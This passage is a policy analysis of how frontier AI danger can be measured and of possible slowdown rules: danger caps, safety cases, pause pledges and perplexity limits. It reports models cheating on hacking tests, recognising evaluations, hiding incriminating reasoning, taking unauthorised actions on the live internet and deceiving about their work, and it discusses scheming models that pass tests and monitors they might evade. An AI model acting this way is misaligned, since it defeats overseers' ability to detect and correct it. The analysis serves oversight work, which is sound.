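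An assessor also can't infer bad behaviour from capability. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested tried to cheat on some hacking exercises, but more capable models did not consistently try more often. AISI thinks the details of each model's training strongly affect how often it tries. A government therefore has to measure the tendencies of every new model separately.

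### Tests that models recognise

These measurements are also reliable only if a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. Evaluators can check this to some extent by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes down as it works, and counting how often it mentions that it may be in a test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% of GPT-5.5's. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Because of these remarks, and because it had only three days for its tests, Apollo did not treat the low rates of misbehaviour it saw as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

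Test results can mislead in either direction when a model recognizes that it is being tested. The model may behave well because it expects to be graded, or attack a target because it has correctly worked out that the target is fake. AISI considers test recognition the main limitation of its supply-chain test. It also knows of real security incidents in which models from other developers wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated and then acted outside their instructions. A model that believes its environment is simulated could therefore still do real harm.

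OpenAI has tried to make its tests harder to recognise. It took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to AI models and had Sol and Astra each produce the next step, while another model simulated the computer system's responses. A judging model asked to pick the real record from a pair chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour and Sol received 73. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, more than three times Sol's rate, but its advantage over Sol in flags was about as large when OpenAI excluded every case in which either model showed such awareness.

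That is the best evidence that Astra's improvement is real, but OpenAI found the misbehaviour by judging the models' written reasoning, and it also reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. Some of the fall in flags could therefore come from poorer detection. OpenAI says that if later models continue the trend, it would probably soon be much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. AISI has found similar limits. Models often wrote nothing about the actions that AISI classed as cheating, and when asked afterwards, they described those actions as wrong less than half the time.

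A good result is therefore hard to interpret. In June, METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR wrote that it might be more concerned if future models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to avoid detection. The same test measures both how well a model behaves and how well it hides misbehavior. To tell the two apart, METR says, an outsider would need deep access to the developer's internal systems, which conventional pre-release testing does not provide.

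### The world outside the test

Even an assessor who knew what a model could do and how often it would try would still need to know whom it would attack and what defenses it would face to estimate the harm.

Zero Energy, AISI's simulated company, had automatic protection on its computers but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack. It was small, had no real users and kept everything on its own premises, whereas most organisations use cloud services. For these reasons the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. It also warns that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Because organisations differ so much, estimating the danger would require knowing how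 many hospitals and power companies are more secure than Zero Energy and how many are less secure. The estimate would also go out of date as they improved their defences.

The danger also depends on who has the model. In July 2026 AISI found that the best models anyone can download were about as good at hacking as the best restricted models had been four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. A company's safeguards do little once people can run a similar model on their own machines, so a measurement of danger would have to cover models the company does not control.

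Safeguards on restricted models have improved by every published measure, but the size of the improvement depends on the measure. The UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (December 2025) describes a roughly 40-fold increase between model generations in the time government testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules, from minutes to several hours. It adds that every system tested was still vulnerable to some bypass. OpenAI measures how often a model obeys malicious instructions planted in material it reads. In its own automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23%, or about eighteen times fewer failures. On a set of attacks assembled by the security firm Gray Swan, where attackers had 15 attempts at each scenario, the success rate fell from 27% to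 8.5%, only about a threefold improvement.

An assessor needs to know how much a better safeguard lowers the danger, and none of these factors measures that. If defeating a safeguard takes 40 times as long, people who would have given up after ten minutes will fail, but a criminal group with a month to spare may succeed as before. The reduction in danger therefore depends on how many attackers of each kind there are, and nobody has a count.

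### From misbehaviour to catastrophe

The test with 54,218 coding tasks also shows that finding no failures doesn't rule out rare ones. OpenAI graded misbehaviour from 0 to 4, reserving 4 for actions that form part of a broader harmful plan. Neither model received a 4, which rules out a high rate of such actions. But when a test finds no failures in *n* independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the usual 95% confidence level, or about one in 18,000 here.

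If a company ran a million such tasks a month (an invented number), finding zero of these actions in the test would be compatible with up to 55 of them every month. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below one in a million, OpenAI would have needed to find none in three million tasks. Even this assumes that the test tasks resemble future ones and that the model does not act differently when it recognises a test.

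An assessor would then have to estimate how many harmful plans would end in disaster. A plan might fail because the model was incompetent, because a person noticed, or because the plan was foolish to begin with. Engineers can calculate what happens in the reactor after the pumps stop because they understand how the fuel heats up. Nobody has a comparable account of how a misbehaving AI system would get from stolen credentials to permanent control over people, and those who have tried to give one disagree about nearly every step. This is the largest gap in the assessment, and better tests of models alone will not close it.

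### Estimates of the whole danger

Many experts skip the chain and estimate the total directly. The results vary enormously, partly because they describe different events.

| Source of the estimate | Probability | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys of AI researchers | About 5–10% (medians) | Human extinction or something similarly bad | None stated |
| Yoshua Bengio, AI researcher | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | None stated |
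| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation | None stated |
| AI Futures Project's worked example | 75% | People irreversibly lose control of AI | About 18 months at full speed |

Estimates of the danger vary widely, which the median does not show. Scher and colleagues report that 38% of respondents to one 2023 survey put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if somebody builds AI that can outperform people at every task.

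The 75% figure covers the period from when AI fully automates software engineering to when it surpasses the best human experts at almost everything. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, converts it into a hazard, the monthly chance of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet. If *H* is the sum of the monthly hazards, the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), so 75% corresponds to a total of about 1.39. Spread evenly over 18 months, that is a hazard of nearly 8% a month. A researcher who estimated a 5% risk for the same period would get about 0.3% a month. On the lower estimate, an average month would meet the AI Futures Project's suggested cap of 1% without any slowdown, while on the higher one the hazard would be almost eight times the cap.

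People usually settle disagreements about risk by checking who has been right before. A weather forecaster might give a 70% chance of rain hundreds of times, and anyone can count how often it rained on those days. Nobody's forecasts of an AI catastrophe can be scored this way, because there hasn't been one.

Months without a catastrophe would be weak evidence of safety, even once the dangerous period had begun. At a steady hazard of 8% a month, a full year would pass without a catastrophe about 40% of the time, compared with about 97% at 0.3% a month. Someone who began by thinking the two monthly rates equally likely would still give the higher one a probability of almost 30% after a year without a catastrophe, when two-thirds of the 18 months would be over.

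Other dangerous industries learned from smaller accidents. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that this may not work for AI because harm could be irreversible, capabilities can improve faster than safeguards, and a system might conceal what it can do. One can add that developers replace their models every few months. An airline can collect twenty years of data on one type of aircraft, but most of the data on AI models concerns models that developers have already replaced.

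Experts could build a useful track record on nearer-term questions, such as which tests models will pass by next summer. AISI's failed prediction about Zero Energy, for example, was a forecast that people could check. But someone might be very good at predicting capabilities and still have no idea whether a highly capable system would act against its developers.

### "Low" and "very low"

Companies' own risk reports mostly describe the total danger with grades such as "low" or "very low" instead of numbers. Evaluators also use grades. METR, for example, called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk incremental improvement with respect to automated AI research and models that spread by themselves. Given how little anyone knows about the danger, such grades at least avoid the false precision of a figure like 0.4%.

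When a company grades a model's catastrophic risk as "low", a reader cannot tell whether that means one chance in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand. Two companies may use the word for quite different risks, and one company may change its meaning from one model to the next without anyone noticing. OpenAI describes the overall prevalence of misbehaviour in its simulated coding tasks as "very low", but it also publishes the counts, so readers can judge whether 34 severe cases in 54,218 tasks is a lot. Grades for catastrophic risk usually come without comparable figures that a reader could use to dispute them.

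Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Their thresholds often relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable conditions attached, which leaves outsiders without a clearly stated limit to enforce. Several companies also measured their risk relative to competitors, a measure that could stay the same while every company's risk rose. The study covers what companies had written down in 2025, and some may have been more careful in practice.

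OpenAI's "Critical" rating for Astra's hacking abilities is more definite, but it grades capability and doesn't estimate the probability that anyone will be harmed. OpenAI gave the rating after the model had, among other things, broken out of a web browser's protections and taken full control of a hardened operating system. Other people can try to repeat these demonstrations.

### What partial measurements can show

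However, people rarely measure a danger completely before acting on it. A doctor who can't calculate a patient's chance of a heart attack can still tell from rising blood pressure that the risk is growing. Similarly, incidents, near misses and narrow tests might show whether the danger from AI is growing, even if nobody can say how large it is.

This clearly works for some parts of the chain. Success on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, and in May 2026 AISI reported that recent models were exceeding its earlier trends. Sol failed Zero Energy every time, and its successors solved it in every completed run. Any single test can be disputed, but these results make it hard to doubt that hacking ability has increased.

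Near misses provide evidence that simulations cannot, because nobody has to wonder whether the situation was realistic enough. AISI had a near miss in 2026, when agents in 10 of 122 runs of a single hacking exercise took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's model Mythos 5 and 2 by Sol, and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The Hugging Face break-in in July and an OpenAI agent's intrusion into an Australian government health-statistics portal were similar failures. Together, these incidents refute the claim that models misbehave only in artificial tests.

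Incident counts rise when people use more agents and when companies monitor them better, so a jump from five reported incidents to twenty might even reflect an improvement in safety. The AISI figure, 10 runs out of 122, is more useful than most because it includes the total number of runs. It is also uncertain whether these incidents are small versions of the catastrophe people fear. OpenAI attributes most misbehaviour in its coding tasks to overeagerness and a loose reading of instructions. A falling rate of incidents is good news if a loss of control would come from the same fault in a more capable system, but it may reveal little about the danger if the loss would come from a system that deliberately waits for its chance. AISI calls the detection of new kinds of failure an urgent and open technical question.

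The larger difficulty is that the partial measurements do not all move in the same direction. Since 2025, capability has risen and downloadable models have narrowed the gap in hacking, which both increase the danger. Safeguards against misuse have become stronger, which reduces it. Tests of behaviour have given mixed results, and written reasoning has become a less reliable guide. Whether the total danger has risen depends on how much weight each change deserves, and choosing the weights requires some view of the whole chain. Many people who look at this list will conclude, probably correctly, that the danger is growing, but they will be relying on judgement.

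Partial measurements are more useful when most of the chain stays fixed. If a developer holds back the same model for three more months, repairs faults that testers have found and confirms the repairs on new tests, the safeguards have improved while the model's capability has not changed. The developer can reasonably conclude that the model has become safer without knowing how dangerous it was. Some of the present ignorance also comes from rushed testing. AISI warns that rapid release schedules may leave outside evaluators too little time to check their results properly. Apollo, for example, had three days with Astra.

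Knowing whether the risk rose or fell is still not enough to justify a delay under the break-even calculation, where a three-month delay had to reduce the chance of catastrophe by about half a percentage point. Testers can report that severe flags fell by 53% or that a safeguard lasted 40 times as long, but nobody knows how to convert either figure into a change in that chance.

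## Limits on the danger itself

Under a danger limit, a developer may continue only while somebody judges the danger acceptable. This kind of slowdown depends on measurement more than any other, because the estimate of the danger determines whether work continues. It is attractive because a company that finds a way to make its models safer may go faster, whereas a cap on computing power would hold it back as much as before.

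### From safety case to decision

The developer begins by writing a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer might argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, or that it would not try. Tests can support the first claim fairly well, but it stops being true as models improve. For instance, OpenAI can hardly argue that Astra is too weak to do serious damage by hacking. The developer must then rely on its safeguards and the model's tendencies, which testers measure much less well.

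Outside assessors then estimate the risk. In the AI Futures Project's proposed version, several independent organisations have roughly the access of an employee, and each estimates the chance that the company's operations will cause an existential catastrophe within a set period, such as the next month. The government takes a weighted average, using the same weights for every company, and compares it with a cap. A company above the cap has to change something, perhaps by withdrawing a misbehaving model, monitoring its AI agents more closely or postponing a training run.

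The group's example of a cap is a 1% risk per company per month. It derives this figure by supposing that the United States could reduce the chance of an irreversible AI takeover from 75% at full speed to about 40% while staying ahead of China. Three companies each running a 1% risk every month would reach a combined risk of 40% after about 17 months. The cap therefore reflects what one country might manage alone, and the group calls it "enormously high". For comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The group would adjust the cap if China adopted similar rules or sped up.

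The assessors also need to agree on which event they are estimating the probability of, because an AI takeover would probably happen in many steps. A billion deaths would be an unmistakable sign, but by then governments might have lost the power to intervene. An earlier sign, such as a chief executive being unable to turn off the company's data centre, is more useful but harder to define.

### Gates without a number

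Most proposals leave out the numerical cap and require only that the risk be acceptable. Leicht would combine such safety gates in sequence with limits on research inputs and on the speed of progress.

In June 2026, Amodei called for mandatory tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The Greek outlet InfoCom reports in *Η Anthropic θέλει κρατικό έλεγχο για AI μοντέλα υψηλού κινδύνου* (2026) that his proposal would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model with unacceptable risks. Public bodies could run the tests, as could private ones that the state approves and inspects.

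On 30 November Amodei widened the proposal to cover training and use inside a company, where a break-in like the one at Hugging Face can begin. In a passage Lifland quotes, Amodei proposes requiring a risk assessment each time a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally. The government could block either activity, but only through a defined administrative process that prevents "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

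This power would need a law, and President Trump opposes binding rules. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* points out that overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. After the November elections the Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives, so they would need many Republican votes.

OpenAI has so far built gates that it operates itself. On 29 September it published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model practises tasks and an automatic grader rewards its successes. Among other things, the guidelines recommend a limit on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested, beyond which training must stop. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes OpenAI as calling safety cases "an aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledged that it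 would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before it reaches the public. An internal advisory group may review these decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, but no outsider has to agree.

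A gate of this kind can stop a model. In September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and more inclined to continue without permission, as thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI didn't need to know the chance of a catastrophe, since it could compare the two models on the same kinds of test. But the comparison could not show that the predecessor, which the public was already using, was safe enough. OpenAI also gave up fairly little by cancelling, because it had released that predecessor less than a month earlier and could reuse the cancelled model's base.

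### When assessors disagree

Suppose the cap on risk is 1% a month and three assessors examine a company. Two put its risk at 0.3% a month and the third at 8%. With equal weights the average is about 2.9%, so the company must stop, although two of the three would let it continue. If the government used the median instead, the estimate would be 0.3% and the company could continue.

The weights matter just as much. The company passes only if the third assessor has less than one eleventh of the total weight. The government could therefore largely determine the result by choosing the assessors, before any of them had looked at the company. Real improvements might also not change the result. If all three assessors halved their estimates of the company's risk, the average would still be above 1.4%.

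Assessors who disagree about whether a model is scheming have more trouble finding evidence that would bring their estimates together than they would in an ordinary dispute about risk. A scheming model pretends to share its developer's aims while pursuing others. According to *AI companies are unlikely to make high assurance safety cases*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a developer trying to bring the existential risk down to 0.25% would need evidence 13 times as likely to appear if the AI is safe as if it is not, even after several optimistic assumptions.

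Evidence of that strength would lower a risk of about 3% to 0.25%. A clean test result may be much weaker evidence. If a safe model always passes a test and a scheming model passes nine times out of ten because it recognises the test, a pass is only 1.1 times as likely from the safe model. Repeating the test hardly helps if the scheming model recognises it every time. The essay adds that a model may well have an 80% chance of being safe even if no one can show that it is.

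### Who holds the evidence

The assessors also depend on the company they assess. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded in November 2026 that progress there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from their report, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Readers therefore mostly cannot judge how convincing the conclusion is. Evaluators such as METR also get access only on the companies' terms.

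Anthropic said the missing data could have helped competitors speed up their own research. That is both a commercial and a safety reason to withhold it, since publishing the evidence might accelerate the progress that worries people. A government could give assessors the full data in confidence, but the public would then have to trust the assessors without being able to check their disagreements.

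Written risk reports have a similar weakness. thezvi values the reports that Anthropic and OpenAI publish, which often contain embarrassing admissions, but he doubts anyone could specify a report that would be hard for a determined company to game. He says Anthropic has already written a safety framework to satisfy a California law while keeping a separate policy for its real decisions.

If the assessors cannot reach a clear answer in time, the outcome depends on the law's default. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposal that would require the American government's AI testing centre, CAISI, to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed a deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would constrain developers only as far as CAISI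 had the staff and tools to keep up.

The opposite default would keep a model blocked until the assessors approved it. That would protect the public from a rushed approval but also let a slow or hostile authority stop a company indefinitely. The AI Futures Project worries that a government could use risk assessments to punish a company it dislikes. A cap on computing power would apply equally to every company, and an inspector who ignored a violation could be caught. Bias in a risk assessment is much harder to prove because the rules call for judgement.

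### What became of the companies' promises to pause

AI companies have been promising since 2023 to stop if the danger becomes too great. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published that September, committed it to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to keep them safe. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would define.

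OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability, and also during development for those with "Critical" capability. Capability triggers the requirement, but work can continue once the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that an internal group gives advice and OpenAI's management makes the final decision. OpenAI may relax its rules when a rival releases a high-risk model, but only if the overall level of risk does not increase. The company would need the missing measure of danger to apply that condition properly.

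In version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor and Transformer reported at the time that it would now pause for that reason only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

Anthropic cited both measurement and competition. It said in its announcement that the old capability thresholds had proved more ambiguous than expected, because a model could clearly approach one and nobody could tell whether it had crossed. It also said that a single company could hardly meet some of the requirements for more advanced models. In the policy itself, Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might become less safe.

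The ambiguity only partly explains the withdrawal. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for help with chemical or biological weapons, and it applied the stricter safeguards anyway. It could have kept a rule of treating every unclear case as a crossing. But such a rule does far more harm to the company when it requires a pause, during which rivals catch up, than when it requires only extra safeguards.

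The exception Anthropic added also concerns its lead, not how well anyone can measure the danger. Competition therefore probably explains most of the decision to drop the pause. Unclear measurement better explains why Anthropic came to rely less on fixed thresholds and more on written reports. The two reasons can't be separated exactly, partly because they are connected. A convincing measurement might have persuaded rivals or governments to accept the same stopping point, and a pause would then have hurt Anthropic much less.

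Anthropic's later promises are looser. In June 2026 it offered to slow down if every rival did the same, which Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* called "a pledge that never has to be kept". In November Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This promise does not depend on competitors, but it doesn't specify what result would convince Anthropic. thezvi sees no explanation of why the company would be convinced in time.

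### Whether to rely on safety cases now

On the day Amodei proposed the power to block training, the AI Futures Project published an argument against a similar idea. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) describes a system in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe to deploy. If the auditors are not convinced, the company must halt development until it has dealt with their concerns.

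Westover first imagines a "magic box" that always detects whether deploying a model would directly cause harm. He thinks relying on it would still be a bad way to set the pace of AI development. Somebody could steal a dangerous model, or the recipe for making it, from a company that never deployed it. Companies would also have a reason to keep models private and to avoid tests in which the models might misbehave, so the public would know less about what AI can do.

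Timing is another problem. Westover compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, with brakes that may be weaker than the driver expects. A promise to stop later also does little to persuade other countries, while a company that slows down now shows it is serious by giving up something valuable. A sudden halt later might also leave too little time to negotiate.

Westover expects things to go worse without the magic box. Nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while companies pressed them to let work continue, and they might end up giving dangerous projects official approval. He also allows that a gate could stay closed so long that an adversary builds powerful AI first.

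He would therefore act on what people already know, because he thinks the Hugging Face break-in and the companies' poor security are enough evidence that development at full speed is unsafe. He would start with cruder limits, such as a cap on research computing or a six-month delay before companies use new models in AI research, and develop a science of risk assessment in the meantime.

The best reply comes from the same organisation, the AI Futures Project, which argued in its August comparison of the options that a constant limit on research computing gains most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak. Time is more valuable later, when the risk is higher and more capable models can help with safety research. A danger limit could also respond to a particular fault. If a company catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to the current model, the most useful response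 is to withdraw the current model, which a slower pace alone would not require. A danger limit would also give a company a reason to choose a safer design, even if that design needed ten times as much computing power.

These are real advantages, and some of Westover's objections apply mainly to gates that control only deployment. Amodei's version also covers training and internal use, and its risk assessments include security. The AI Futures Project's cap covers a company's whole operation, although the group concedes that a short-term risk estimate may miss the harm from theft and undervalue long-term safety research. An authority could also slow development earlier by placing the gate before a training run, but the assessors would then be judging a model that did not yet exist.

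The objection about judgement is much harder to answer. The AI Futures Project's danger limit depends on competent assessors and needs more preparation than the other options, and a slowdown of a few months leaves little time to prepare. Limits on total danger are therefore a poor choice for the first months of a slowdown, even if they might eventually be better than cruder limits.

Narrower gates would be easier to operate. 80,000 Hours suggests that Congress could bar companies from training more powerful AI until they fix the security weaknesses that may let China steal their models. On 30 November OpenAI proposed that the industry's first threshold should focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Inspectors could hire hackers to attack a company's systems, or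 plant examples of misbehaviour and count how many the monitors catch, without agreeing on the chance of human extinction. These gates limit only particular causes of danger, so a model that passed might still be dangerous for some other reason.

The two sides also overlap more than the title of Westover's post suggests. Amodei wants a waiting period as well as gates, and Westover accepts that risk assessments should inform the pace. Lifland expects contested judgements whenever a government decides whether to block a model, but he still thinks it should have that power. Without it, the companies would make the same judgements about their own work.

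## Limits on measured capability

If assessors can't agree on how dangerous a model is, a government or the industry could limit something easier to measure, such as what the model can do. Under a capability limit, developers must stop or slow down once their models reach a set score, whatever anyone believes about the danger. The best-known proposal is OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published on 22 November 2026. He wants companies to agree on limits that depend partly on how well their models predict text.

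### What perplexity measures

In pretraining, a model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its cross-entropy loss on each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss on a text is the average over its tokens, and a lower loss means better predictions.

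Suppose a model gives the correct next three tokens of a program probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10%. Its losses are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, which average 1.03. Since e^(−1.03) is about 0.36, the model would have had the same average loss if it had given each correct token a probability of about 36%. This is lower than the ordinary average of 50% because the loss rises steeply when the model gives a correct token a low probability.

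Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, or about 2.8 in this example. The model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains that the company tests its models on a fixed snapshot of its own code, which it keeps out of their training data. The probabilities below assume natural logarithms, as is usual in the field.

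| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Next range of interest | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

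Small differences in loss compound over many tokens. A model with a loss of 0.76 assigns a typical 100-token passage about three million times the probability that a model with a loss of 0.91 does. Predicting a program that well requires some grasp of what the program does, so researchers treat loss as a sign of general ability.

### The proposed limit

Pachocki thinks that pretraining creates a model's abilities and that later training mostly draws them out. OpenAI had been giving its models open math problems for more than a year, and the groundbreaking results began when it switched to a model at about 0.76. He thinks pretraining research could jump similarly as early as 2027, and he doubts that alignment and monitoring would keep up.

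The loss is already falling much faster than it used to. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, finds that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then. At the newer rate, a developer would get from 0.76 to the 0.68–0.70 range in five or six months, compared with roughly three years at the older rate. The newer rate comes from only about nine months of models, so it may not last. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, and to a smaller extent to automation, though it says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

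Under Pachocki's rule, companies would commit not to cross a shared limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. They would then agree on the next limit. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. He expects existing alignment checks to get worse as the loss falls, and models to get better at recognising tests.

OpenAI's chief scientist did not say what the milestone should be. He also set no first limit or date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. His proposal does not say how to measure the milestone or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) reports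 that OpenAI employees told early critics they weren't making a specific proposal.

A finished rule might forbid anyone to train a model below 0.70 until monitors catch 99 of every 100 acts of sabotage that testers plant. These numbers are invented, but an inspector could check both. The companies would still have to explain why they chose them.

### Comparing companies

Companies split text into tokens differently, and this alone can change a model's score, which is its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 910. If one company's software splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other's splits it into 1,300, the first model scores 0.91 and the second 0.70. A limit that doesn't correct for this would place the first model at GPT-4's level and the second at the point where unexplored capability begins.

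This is a practical problem because Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, so, as Davidmanheim points out, an unadjusted comparison would make Anthropic look much closer to any limit. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this is not hard, and they are right about the arithmetic. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggests measuring bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the length of the text in bytes instead of tokens. Both models in the example would then get the same score. Part of Davidmanheim's complaint is that a company that wants a common rule shouldn't leave its rivals to explain why the rule needs changing to be fair to them.

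Agreeing on the test text is harder. Models trained mainly on code will do better on a test made of code, even if they are no more capable in general. Pachocki concedes that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 for this reason. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the dramatic shape of OpenAI's graph may be an artefact of how it was measured, since newer models train more on code. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi calls this possible but doubtful, and adds that GPT-4o also splits text differently from GPT-4.

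There is some evidence against Ord's explanation. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the loss of publicly downloadable models on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, using only material written after the models' training data ended. The three measures correlated strongly. This makes it less likely that the choice of code explains OpenAI's graph, although OpenAI's models were not in the sample.

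Microsoft has shown that base models from different companies can be compared directly. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's code and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. The numbers are comparable because the two companies split text in the same way. Suleyman calls this access a special case and expects companies to need other test sets. An outside body would probably have to keep such a set secret, because a company that had the text could train on it or make its model predict it badly.

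### Progress after pretraining

A limit on loss also misses whatever capability developers add after pretraining, a weakness Pachocki himself acknowledges. For example, reasoning in a chain of thought makes a model much more capable but does not reduce its perplexity.

A loss limit can miss differences in capability, as OpenAI's models show. thezvi observes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, scored better than either and close to the much later GPT-5.5. Yet many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI believes that OpenAI itself thought it was worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models. A limit set between the scores of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed GPT-5.2, the more capable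 model.

Ivanov estimated how much a cap would slow progress. He fitted an equation to 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, predicting each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its base model's loss and its release date. Among models with the same loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%.

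If these results apply to the leading companies, a year at a fixed loss would produce about as much progress as six ordinary months. The cap would delay progress by roughly six months, with a confidence interval of three to eight. Many advocates want a slowdown of about that length, and Ivanov remarks that half speed may even be the right amount.

He warns that the results may not apply, particularly once a cap leaves post-training and extra computing during use as the only ways to improve a model. Companies would then move staff and chips into that work, and the cap would gain less time. The results could also err in the other direction, because developers of downloadable models can train them on the answers of stronger restricted models. Some of the 6.9 points may therefore come from copying, which a company at the frontier can't do.

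### Abilities that nobody predicted

Pachocki ties each score to new abilities, but only in hindsight. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for decades, responded that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. OpenAI largely agrees. Pachocki writes that it was not clear in advance that hacking and mathematical ability would appear at these scores. He does not know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and says that OpenAI may not be testing for it today.

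The link between loss and any one ability may also be looser than it looks on the graph. thezvi accepts that the mathematical results arrived with the model at 0.76 but questions whether the lower loss caused them, since almost everything about the models was improving too. Ivanov's equation separates loss from release date, and loss still matters, but the equation predicts an overall score and can't be used to predict when a model will learn to design a virus.

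Forecasting is even harder because nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach. Some of any text is unpredictable even in principle, such as the name a programmer picks for a variable, so this floor is above zero. If the floor on OpenAI's code is 0.60, a model that improves from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 44% of the removable error. If the floor is 0.30, the same improvement removes only 15%. Pachocki expects each small reduction in loss to bring a larger leap in intelligence as models approach the floor, so evenly spaced limits on loss could allow larger and larger steps in capability.

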